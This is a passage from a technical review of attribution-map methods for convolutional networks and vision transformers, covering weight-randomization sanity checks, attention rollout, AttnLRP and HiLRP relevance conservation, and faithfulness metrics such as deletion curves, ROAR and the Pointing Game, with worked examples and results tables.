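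Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each map's scores are:

1. Compute the map with the trained network and sort its scores into 100 bins.
2. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of scores in bin i.
3. Randomize all the weights, compute the map again, and calculate its entropy H′.
4. Report the relative rise, q = (H′ − H)/H.

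With only four bins, a trained network's map might have 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of the others, for an entropy of about 0.94. If the random network's scores are spread evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is about 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful explanation of it should also be more disordered.

This version needs only two maps and no similarity measure. But a histogram records only how many pixels have each score, not where those pixels are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, q would still be zero even though the map had completely changed.

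Hedström and colleagues applied the repaired test to ten attribution methods, with purely random maps as a control. No method ranked best across datasets and networks. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their 2018 order. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule. Because the test can rank random maps above real methods, its rankings are a poor basis for choosing a method.

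They also scored the tests for reliability, based on whether the results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. The repairs improve the score only slightly. Averaged over the 16 combinations of data, network and methods that they report, the original test scores 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65.

### A method designed to pass

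*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) changes the attribution method instead of the test. Its method, Competitive Gradient × Input, computes gradient times input for every class. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that score is positive and higher than its score for any other class, or negative and lower than for any other. Otherwise the score is set to zero. For example, a pixel that scores 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird" gets zero in the cat map, while a pixel that scores 4, 1 and −1 for the same classes keeps its 4.

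In a random network with k classes, every class is equally likely to win a pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k. 1 − 2/k is closer because a class can win in two ways, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the map goes almost blank under either estimate. The map did go almost blank when they randomized any layer of VGG-19. In a trained network, the chosen class's gradient matches the image better than the other classes' gradients do, so more of its pixels stay nonzero.

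The competition between classes removes pixels that support several of them equally, which is a sensible aim. Passing the randomization test is weak evidence, because the pass follows from comparing many random numbers and would occur whatever the trained network's scores were. A test also can't be an independent check on a method designed around it.

### SplitLRP and the choice of measure

A recent use of the test shows how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights, then applies existing attribution methods to the pair. SplitLRP is the paper's version of relevance propagation, and SplitCAM combines activations with gradients somewhat as Grad-CAM does.

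They randomized the three fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 and compared maps for 566 images. Higher numbers mean that the maps changed less:

| Method | Signed rank correlation | Histograms of gradients | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999–1.000 | 0.994–0.998 | 0.446–0.562 |
| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
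| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.096–0.729 | 0.724–0.804 | 0.148–0.319 |

SplitLRP changed more than Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT as measured by SSIM, but it hardly changed as measured by rank correlation. Rank correlation is the better guide here, because rescaling the scores can lower the SSIM without changing the order of the pixels.

Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitLRP as fairly insensitive to the randomization and attribute this to the very large gradients that non-negative weights produce. The rank-one collapse may also contribute, since it too arises from non-negative matrices. SplitLRP still did well when they deleted high-scoring pixels. Binder and colleagues had found the same combination of low sensitivity to randomization and good pixel-deletion results in older methods.

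For SplitCAM, they read the low similarities as a sign of "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". Only their SSIM results support this. Most SplitCAM versions had a higher rank correlation than Integrated Gradients, and all had higher histogram scores.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues report that randomization affects the maps of every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this condition may be too weak to separate the available methods.

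A randomization test gives stronger evidence when the researcher specifies which layers the map should depend on. If randomizing the top layers changes the logits but not the order of the map's signed scores, the map can't explain the choice of class, though it may still show where the lower layers respond. If the image contains only one object, or the comparison uses absolute values, a similar map doesn't justify that conclusion until a researcher has repeated the test without those limitations.

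Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a passed randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* treats the low similarity between HiT's maps before and after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Even the degree of dependence varied with the measure used, since the maps were more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation. Testing whether HiT used the highlighted patches requires changing the patches rather than the weights.

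## Attribution maps built for transformers

The easiest map to get from a vision transformer is the class token's attention in the last layer. The network already computes these weights, one for each patch, and in a model trained with DINO they trace the outlines of objects. But an attention weight measures only how much the class token takes from another token, and the effect on the prediction also depends on what information it takes.

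### What attention weights leave out

A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* extends this sum to all the heads in a layer, so that every token j contributes one vector to the class token:

output = b + Σⱼ Σₕ aⱼʰ · vⱼʰ · Wʰ

Here aⱼʰ is the weight that head h gives token j, vⱼʰ is the token's value vector in that head, Wʰ is the head's part of the output matrix, and b is a bias. An attention map shows only the weights aⱼʰ.

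Suppose one attention head gives two patches weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their value vectors are (0.2, 0.1) and (2, −1) after multiplication by the output matrix. The patches then contribute (0.14, 0.07) and (0.6, −0.3). If the first component is added to the logit for "cat" and the second to the logit for "dog", the second patch raises the "cat" logit about four times as much as the first patch does, and it lowers the "dog" logit. The attention map is the same for both classes and ranks the first patch higher.

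The feed-forward layers can strengthen or cancel the information that attention brings in, and the attention weights don't reflect this either. Because information mixes between tokens from layer to layer, a high weight on the beak's token doesn't necessarily mean that the beak affected the prediction.

The HiT architecture from the same paper avoids these problems by preventing patch tokens from attending to one another and having the class token skip the feed-forward layers. The final class token is then exactly a sum over patches and layers, and the patches' contributions add up to the logit. A standard vision transformer has neither restriction, so its class token can't be split by patch in this way.

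Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of language models. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that they could often find very different attention weights that led to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a second set of weights doesn't rule out the first as an explanation, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Both papers studied mainly recurrent networks, which predate transformers. The omissions described above follow from the formula, so they remain however that dispute is resolved.

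### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, deals with the mixing of tokens across layers. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix A, whose row i holds the weights that token i gives to every token. To account for the residual stream, which carries each token forward unchanged, it replaces A by

Ã = ½(A + I)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies these matrices across the layers:

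rollout = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

The class token's row of the product, without its entry for itself, is the map.

The table below gives a worked example for a network with a class token, two patches and two layers. Each triple lists the weights on the class token, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Row | Ã₁ | Ã₂ | Ã₂ · Ã₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class token | (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.46, 0.28, 0.26) |
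| Patch 1 | (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | (0.16, 0.455, 0.385) |
| Patch 2 | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | (0.16, 0.205, 0.635) |

In the second layer, the class token takes three times as much from patch 1 as from patch 2. But by then, patch 1's token also contains information from patch 2. Rollout accounts for this by adding up the contributions from every route. For patch 2, these are 0.6 × 0.15 through the class token, 0.3 × 0.30 through patch 1 and 0.1 × 0.80 through patch 2 itself, for a total of 0.26. Patch 1 gets 0.28, so their scores are almost equal.

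The factor of ½ assumes that the attention step and the residual stream contribute equally to every token. In a trained network their sizes vary, and rollout doesn't measure them. It still ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the class being explained.

### What many layers do to rollout

The matrices in rollout have no negative entries, and each row adds up to one. As with the z⁺ rule, multiplying such matrices averages away differences, here between the rows. In the example, the class token's weights in the three rows are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10 after one layer, and 0.46, 0.16 and 0.16 after two, so the gap between the first row and the others halves from 0.60 to 0.30.

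The theorem of Sixt and colleagues suggests that rollout also collapses to rank one, though they did not test it on attention matrices. In a deep enough network, all the rows of the rollout matrix would then become nearly equal, so the class token's map would look much like the map for any background patch.

How quickly the rows converge depends on how widely the tokens attend. If every token attended equally to all tokens, any two rows of a 12-layer product would differ by at most 1/4096 in any entry. If every token attended only to itself, the rows would never get closer. Trained networks lie between these extremes, and 12 layers may not be enough to make the rows equal. Even if the rows did become equal, the row they shared would still depend on the image and on the query and key weights, so randomizing those weights can still change the rollout map.

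The rollout formula contains only attention matrices, so it ignores the classifier head, the final matrix that turns the class token into logits. The last layer's value vectors and feed-forward weights have no effect on it either. Rollout therefore fails the first stage of the cascading randomization test by construction.

### Bringing in the class

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf kept the multiplication across layers but changed what goes into the matrices. For each layer, their method computes the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to every attention weight, written ∇A, and the relevance R that a form of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the same weight. It multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

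Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The gradient adds much of the information that raw attention lacks, because it combines each patch's value vector with the weights for each class. In the cat and dog example, the gradient with respect to the second patch's attention weight is 2 for the "cat" logit and −1 for the "dog" logit. A simpler version that the same researchers published later in 2021 uses the attention weight itself in place of R. For "cat" it gives the patches 0.14 and 0.6, which are exactly their contributions in this one-layer example. For "dog" it gives 0.07 and 0, because it replaces the second patch's negative score with 0.

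The method thus can't show evidence against a class. Its maps give each patch only one score, and the scores don't add up to the logit. Because the matrices are non-negative, their product may also lose detail over many layers. But the class gradient enters at every layer, so a map that has lost detail could still differ between classes, unlike a rollout map, which is the same for every class.

### AttnLRP

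AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends relevance propagation to the steps inside an attention block. This required new rules for softmax, normalization, and the multiplication of two activations. The method sends relevance back to the pixels rather than combining attention maps.

At a normalization step, AttnLRP passes relevance through unchanged, as if the rescaling factor were a constant. At a multiplication, such as attention weight times value, it gives half the relevance to each factor. For softmax, it uses a first-order approximation. If sᵢ are the attention scores, aᵢ the weights that softmax computes from them, and rᵢ the relevance that has reached each weight, then score i receives

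Rᵢ = sᵢ · (rᵢ − aᵢ · Σⱼ rⱼ)

Under this rule, a token's score gains relevance when its attention weight has received a share of the total relevance larger than the weight itself. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If these weights hold relevance of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores receive about 0.27, −0.14 and 0, which add up to only about an eighth of the original relevance. The rest goes to the constant term of the approximation, and the rule doesn't pass it on to any input.

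*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.29 of the relevance remained with the softmax rule. Conservative propagation (Ali and colleagues, 2022), which holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the value vectors, retained 0.82. On ViT-B, the softmax rule localized objects better than conservative propagation, but its conservation error was more than twice as large.

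The two rules also measure different things. With the attention weights fixed, the scores reflect the information the network took from each patch, but not what determined those weights. A patch that matters only because its key draws attention away from other patches therefore gets no credit for that effect. The softmax rule can credit it, but the scores then no longer add up to the logit.

### How relevance vanishes or inflates

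Both sets of rules cover the standard vision transformer but not the additional steps in Swin and other hierarchical designs, such as merging four tokens into one. Software for AttnLRP typically computes gradient times input with modified gradients. At a step without a rule, it can use the ordinary gradient and still run, but the resulting relevance may be wrong.

Normalization is the clearest case. Take a function that divides its first input by the length of the whole vector:

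f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

Suppose a function divides the first input by the length of the input vector. At x = (3, 4), the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. This happens at every point, for any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are scaled together. Holding the length fixed at 5 when computing the gradient instead gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. Normalization layers in transformers behave in nearly the same way, so a single layer without such a rule can bring the total relevance to zero.

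Multiplication can cause the opposite error. For f = a · v, gradient times input assigns the full product to both a and v, so the attributions sum to twice the output unless a rule splits the product between them.

Neither error is necessarily visible in the map. The scores 0.384 and −0.384 sum to zero, but a viewer would still see a brightest spot at the first. Nishankar and colleagues demonstrated this on five networks by applying AttnLRP without the missing rules. They divided the total relevance at the pixels by the logit, so that 1 means perfect conservation, and recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object, using 100 images.

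| Network | Incomplete AttnLRP: total | On object | HiLRP: total | On object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

On Swin-B, the map with three times too much relevance found the object slightly more often than the repaired one.

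### HiLRP's four operations

HiLRP is the repaired method in that table. It avoids deriving new rules for each design by breaking attention and downsampling into four kinds of operation, each with one rule:

- A linear map multiplies activations by fixed weights. It divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, with extra weight on positive ones.
- Bilinear mixing multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. HiLRP holds one fixed and sends all the relevance through the other.
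- Normalization or gating rescales activations by a factor computed from them. HiLRP treats that factor as a constant.
- Reindexing moves numbers around without combining them, and relevance moves with them.

If each step preserves the total, so does any chain of steps. Patch merging in Swin, for example, concatenates four neighboring tokens and multiplies the result by a matrix, which is reindexing followed by a linear map. Shifting the windows only reindexes the tokens. A design with another kind of operation needs a rule for that operation, but the existing rules stay the same.

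A coding mistake can undo all this without raising an error. Some libraries define their own normalization layers, and a program that changes only the standard ones will miss them. HiLRP therefore checks every normalization layer and stops if one runs without its rule.

The same rules can explain scores other than class logits. For CLIP, Nishankar and colleagues explained the cosine similarity between an image and a fixed caption. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so it also has the scale problem. HiLRP therefore holds that denominator constant as well.

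In exact arithmetic, the operations that Nishankar and colleagues tested conserved relevance to within rounding error. At the pixels, however, the totals were only 13% to 77% of the logit, so a user can't read the pixel scores as shares of it. The researchers attribute the loss to the rule they use in the patch embedding and early convolutional layers, and claim exact conservation only for tokens. Someone also has to choose how much extra weight to give positive contributions. On Swin and PVT this choice affected only the map's appearance, but on EfficientViT-B2 it also changed whether the total was reasonable. HiLRP did poorly on MobileViT-v2, whose normalization over the whole image at once is not one of the four operations.

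Even if conservation held perfectly, the scores could be on the wrong patches, as with completeness in Integrated Gradients. Checking the total is still useful, because a wrong total reveals an error in the calculation that the attribution map does not show.

### Patch-grid noise in gradients

Gradient maps of vision transformers often show a faint grid with the same spacing as the patches. The network multiplies every patch by the same matrix to make its token. The backward pass therefore builds the pixel scores in every patch from the same set of patterns, which need not line up at the patch borders.

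Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove the grid and a second source of noise. They write each layer as an operator that depends on its input, L(X), applied to that input. For an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. The gradient then has two parts:

gradient = L(X) + (change in L when X changes) · X

DAVE keeps the first part, called the effective transformation, and discards the second. The function f(x) = x · (1 + 0.01 · sin(1000x)) shows how the second part can cause trouble. The factor in brackets stays within 1% of 1, so the function is almost the same as x. But near x = 1 its derivative swings between about −9 and 11, because the sine term changes so fast. Keeping only the factor in brackets gives a score close to 1.

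To compute the first part, DAVE treats attention weights, normalization factors and the gates inside GELU as constants. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that conservative propagation also holds attention and normalization fixed and follows only the values. Neither method can therefore credit a patch for directing attention.

This step doesn't remove the grid, so DAVE averages over altered copies of the image:

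1. Flip the image at random, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and add noise.
2. Compute the effective transformation for the altered image.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map.
4. Average 50 such maps and multiply the average by the original image.

The patch grid stays fixed while the object moves under it. After step 3 moves the object back, the grid is in a different position in each copy, so it averages out.

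This assumes that a good explanation moves with the object. Wróbel and colleagues support their choice of range by showing that rotations within 20 degrees change the models' probabilities relatively little. But they acknowledge that the patterns DAVE removes are part of the model's behavior. If a prediction depended on how a beak lined up with the patch borders, DAVE would average that dependence out of its map. Like SmoothGrad's, the map describes the network's behavior on similar images as well as on the photograph itself.

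Hierarchical networks depend on their grids even more. When Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole attention windows, Swin-T's internal activations changed slightly, because its windows of seven tokens and its merging in steps of two don't line up after the shift. HiLRP's maps followed the image fairly well: their rank correlation was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

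### High-norm tokens and registers

Other strange spots in attention maps come from the network itself. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues described patch tokens in large vision transformers whose vectors were about ten times as long as those of other tokens. These made up around 2% of all tokens in DINOv2. They appeared mostly in plain background such as sky, where neighboring patches are nearly identical.

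A simple classifier recovered a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from normal ones, but it identified the image's class more accurately. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

An attention map with a bright spot on empty sky may correctly show that the class token reads from that position, yet mislead readers into thinking the sky itself matters. Much of the information at that position came from elsewhere in the image. Removing the spot from the map afterward would make the map more plausible without showing where the information originated.

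Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The network learns to use them for storage during training, and the user discards their outputs. With registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. DINOv3 also uses registers.

The original proposal requires retraining the network, but two papers from 2025 avoid this. Jiang and colleagues found that a small number of hidden units produce the long vectors in CLIP and DINOv2, and redirected the activations of these units into one extra, untrained token while the model was running. Chen and colleagues instead added registers to an existing model and trained a small part of it to match a cleaned-up version of its own patch features. In both cases, a map computed afterward applies to the modified network, not the original. Registers make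 attention maps smoother, but the maps still don't account for the value vectors or the class.

### Randomizing the weights of vision transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* has the broadest randomization results for these methods. It compares maps from a trained ViT-B/16 with maps from a randomized copy on 565 images from 50 ImageNet classes, using absolute rank correlation and histograms of gradients.

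| Method | Absolute rank correlation | Histograms of gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Chefer and colleagues, first version | −0.175 | 0.150 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simpler version | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| Attention rollout | 0.120 | 0.153 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| DAVE | 0.178 | 0.323 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
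| αβ-rule with attention held fixed | 0.454 | 0.469 |

The plain gradient passes the randomization test, as it did on convolutional networks. None of the transformer methods comes close to Guided Backpropagation's result in 2018, when its maps were nearly identical before and after randomization. Integrated Gradients and DAVE both multiply by the image, which raises the absolute rank correlation whatever the weights are. The αβ-rule kept the most of its original ranking.

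KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores whole regions, shows that a single measure can be misleading. Its histograms had a correlation of 0.867, but its rank correlation was only 0.131. KernelSHAP draws its regions from the photograph before it queries the network, so the outlines stay the same even when the scores inside them change.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. It describes a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the logit to the pixels and measures the distance between two networks' paths, from 0 for identical paths to 1 for no overlap. As soon as the first layer was randomized, the distance rose almost to that between two fully random networks, about 0.96 for ViT-B/16. For the αβ-rule, then, the calculation changed far more than the map did. The paper accepts that the map still failed, since a user sees only the map.

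The randomization also left the query, key and value matrices, the normalization layers, the position vectors and the class token at their trained values. Rollout depends on the network only through its attention weights, which the query and key matrices help determine. A full randomization could therefore lower its already low similarity further, and its result is hard to compare with that of a method that depends mainly on the randomized layers.

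*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) randomized all the parameters, but in a much smaller model. The model has two transformer blocks, about 250,000 weights and no class token, and it classifies medical images. The test used only 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. Top overlap in the table is the share of the top 10% of patches in one map that are also in the top 10% of the other, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

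| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Gradient-weighted rollout didn't change at all by cosine similarity but changed completely by rank correlation. This can happen when a map's scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the same scores in reverse order, although the ranking is the opposite. Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity for this reason, but also calls Integrated Gradients the most sensitive method on all the measures. The table doesn't support that, since Grad-CAM has a rank correlation closer to zero,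 and three of the other methods have a lower top overlap.

These tests cover only one standard model and one tiny one, so they don't show how the methods behave on DINOv2, CLIP or Swin, though Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights. Both tables also compare a trained network with one in which most or all of the layers are randomized at once, so they can't show whether a method ignores the layers that choose between classes. Rollout's formula is enough to answer this for rollout, but testing the other methods would require randomizing the classifier head alone.

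## Measuring the faithfulness of attribution maps on vision transformers

An attribution map can depend on the network's weights and still assign the wrong scores to patches. To check the scores, researchers either hide parts of the image and see whether the output changes as expected from the scores, or compare the map with an outline of the object. Only the first method tests the map against the network, because the outline reflects a person's idea of where the evidence should be.

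### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes pixels in the order in which the map ranks them. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the score as an average over all N steps:

deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ p(image without its k highest-scoring pixels)

Here p is the network's probability for the class, and "without" means replacing the pixels with a fill, such as black, the average color or a blurred copy of the image. If the map ranks the most important pixels first, p falls early and the score is low. The insertion test starts from the fill and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a high score is good. Each score is the average height of the curve of p, or the area under the curve.

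Suppose an image has four patches, and p falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 as they are deleted one by one. The deletion score is the mean of these values, 0.125. If the map had ranked the patches in the opposite order, p might have fallen to 0.88, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, for a score of about 0.56.

Only the order of the patch scores affects the result. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the same result as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1, although a viewer would draw different conclusions about the first patch.

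The fill can also change which method scores higher. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network, AHA, to produce maps that do well on these two tests. They compared it on ViT-B/16 with MDA, which searches for the best-scoring map separately for each image. MDA had the higher insertion score with black fill (0.577 against 0.569), but AHA had the higher score with blurred fill (0.666 against 0.656).

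A method that optimizes a test may score well by exploiting weaknesses in the test rather than by identifying evidence in the image. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA to rank whole regions because they expected that ranking single pixels would let it exploit quirks of the classifier. MDA's results suggest that this worry is justified. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, MDA scored higher than TIS, which runs the network on subsets of its tokens, on insertion minus deletion (0.624 versus 0.565). MDA scored lower than TIS (0.498 versus 0.543) on ROAD, a similar test that replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones. AHA scored highest on both, but its lead over TIS was 0.151 on insertion minus deletion, which it was trained on, and 0.012 on ROAD.

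An unfaithful map can more easily score well on average drop, a related measure. Average drop multiplies the image by the map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and records how much of the class probability is lost. A map with a 1 at nearly every pixel leaves the image almost unchanged and gets a nearly perfect score.

### Reading BiCAM's patch-removal scores

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used patch removal to test BiCAM, their attribution method for vision transformers. BiCAM combines the class token's attention to each patch with the patch's value vector and the gradient of the class logit, and adds up the results over the last eight of 12 layers. It keeps negative scores, so it can mark a patch as evidence against the class. The test on ViT-B/16 went as follows:

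1. Rank the 196 patches by score.
2. Set them to zero one at a time, most important first, and compute the area under the accuracy curve.
3. Start again with the intact image and remove the least important patches first.
4. Subtract the area in step 2 from the area in step 3.

The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
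| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues, first version | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM's 0.165 means that accuracy averaged 16.5% over the full course of patch removal. AGCAM, which weights attention by class gradients, has a slightly lower value, so it was slightly better at finding the patches the network needed most. BiCAM has the largest difference because the patches it ranked lowest were dispensable. Its negative scores probably help, because removing evidence against a class should do no harm, and a method that sets negative scores to zero can't tell such patches from neutral ones. BiCAM's lead in the last column therefore matters little to a user who looks only at the brightest spots.

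### Unfamiliar images and missing patches

As with occlusion, the class probability may fall only because the altered image looks unusual. A map can then get a good deletion score by highlighting the patches whose removal causes the largest drops of this kind.

Vision transformers often cope well with missing patches. Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021 that some kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly hidden. Su and Luo's results also suggest this tolerance. In their two-class test on photographs from the VOC dataset, accuracy averaged 93% as they removed patches, starting with those BiCAM rated least important. An average that high means accuracy stayed above 80% for at least about two thirds of the removal.

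This tolerance makes masked images less of a problem, but it can also make regions the network uses look unimportant. As in the earlier saturation example, if either of two regions is enough for the network, hiding small regions one at a time will make neither appear to matter. Hiding many patches together avoids that mistake but produces stranger images.

Attention works with any number of tokens, so a researcher can also drop a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. That leaves no black square for the network to process. However, softmax then divides the dropped token's attention weight among the remaining tokens, and the input differs from the training data if the network was trained only on complete images.

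Even a valid removal test does not establish whether a map explains why the model chose one class over a similar one. Guided Backpropagation's good result in Binder and colleagues' blurring test showed this.

### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. They replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average color, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has seen such images in training, low accuracy must result from the loss of useful information.

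A ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on intact images. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognizes a bird only by its beak, and a faithful map highlights the beak. With the beak removed, the new network can learn to use the wing instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map highlights school buses exactly, removing those pixels leaves bus-shaped holes that the new network can learn to recognize. ROAD fills the holes with noisy values to reduce this leak, and it doesn't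 require retraining. ROAR has to train a new network for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed, which takes a lot of compute for vision transformers that depend on large training sets.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation checks whether the sizes of the scores predict the sizes of the effects. It hides a random set of pixels T, records how far the class output S falls, and compares the fall with the sum of the scores aᵢ in T. After many random sets, it reports

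FC = correlation of Σ aᵢ (over i in T) with S(x) − S(x without T)

A value of 1 means the scores predict the changes perfectly, up to a scale factor. The metric therefore takes into account the size of the scores, not just the pixel ranking that the deletion score uses.

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues used this measure in their benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight backbones, with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The average for every combination of method and backbone was between −0.072 and 0.085, and there was no statistically significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

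This null result probably comes more from the benchmark's settings than from the maps. Each random set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it would rarely change the output much. The benchmark also drew only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23, which is similar to the 0.22 to 0.25 by which the scores for single images varied.

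The benchmark also took the absolute value of every score first. Suppose two patches score 2 and −2, and hiding each one changes the logit exactly as its score predicts. Without the signs, both patches score 2, so the map no longer shows whether hiding a patch raises or lowers the logit.

Another explanation, from the paper in which Nishankar and colleagues introduced HiLRP, is that hiding an important region barely changes a modern vision transformer's output. This can only be part of the explanation, because the benchmark averages for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were just as close to zero. The large differences Su and Luo found on ViT-B/16 also show that hiding enough patches does separate good rankings from bad ones.

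Instead of faithfulness correlation, the HiLRP paper measures how well a map agrees with estimated Shapley values for segments of the image. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with those values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, it was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. The comparison used 50 images. Estimating Shapley values requires hiding segments, so this measure also relies on the model's output for unfamiliar images.

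### The Pointing Game and energy inside the mask

The Pointing Game, the location test behind the rankings described earlier, counts a hit when a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Hits are easy on ImageNet because the objects are large and usually near the center. In the benchmark, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a randomly placed point scored about 0.61. The HiLRP paper tested a central blob that was the same for every image. This blob scored close to the maximum in the Pointing Game and beat every real method on two other localization measures.

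A stricter measure adds up the whole map and reports the share of its "energy", meaning its total score, that lies inside the object's exact outline:

energy inside = Σ aᵢ (over i in the outline) / Σ aᵢ (over all i)

The outlines covered 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores 0.18. Low values across a large background can greatly reduce a map's score. For example, a map with a value of 1 at every object pixel and 0.2 at every background pixel scores only 0.52, although the object stands out clearly.

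The benchmark's scores for Grad-CAM and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Backbone | Grad-CAM: pointing | Grad-CAM: energy | VarGrad: pointing | VarGrad: energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
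| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM has a perfect Pointing Game score on Swin-B, but its maps there put about half their energy outside the object. The benchmark measured energy for only six of the 13 methods, and none of them averaged more than 60% inside the object on any backbone. VarGrad puts at least as much energy inside the object as Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones.

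### How far the benchmark's rankings carry over

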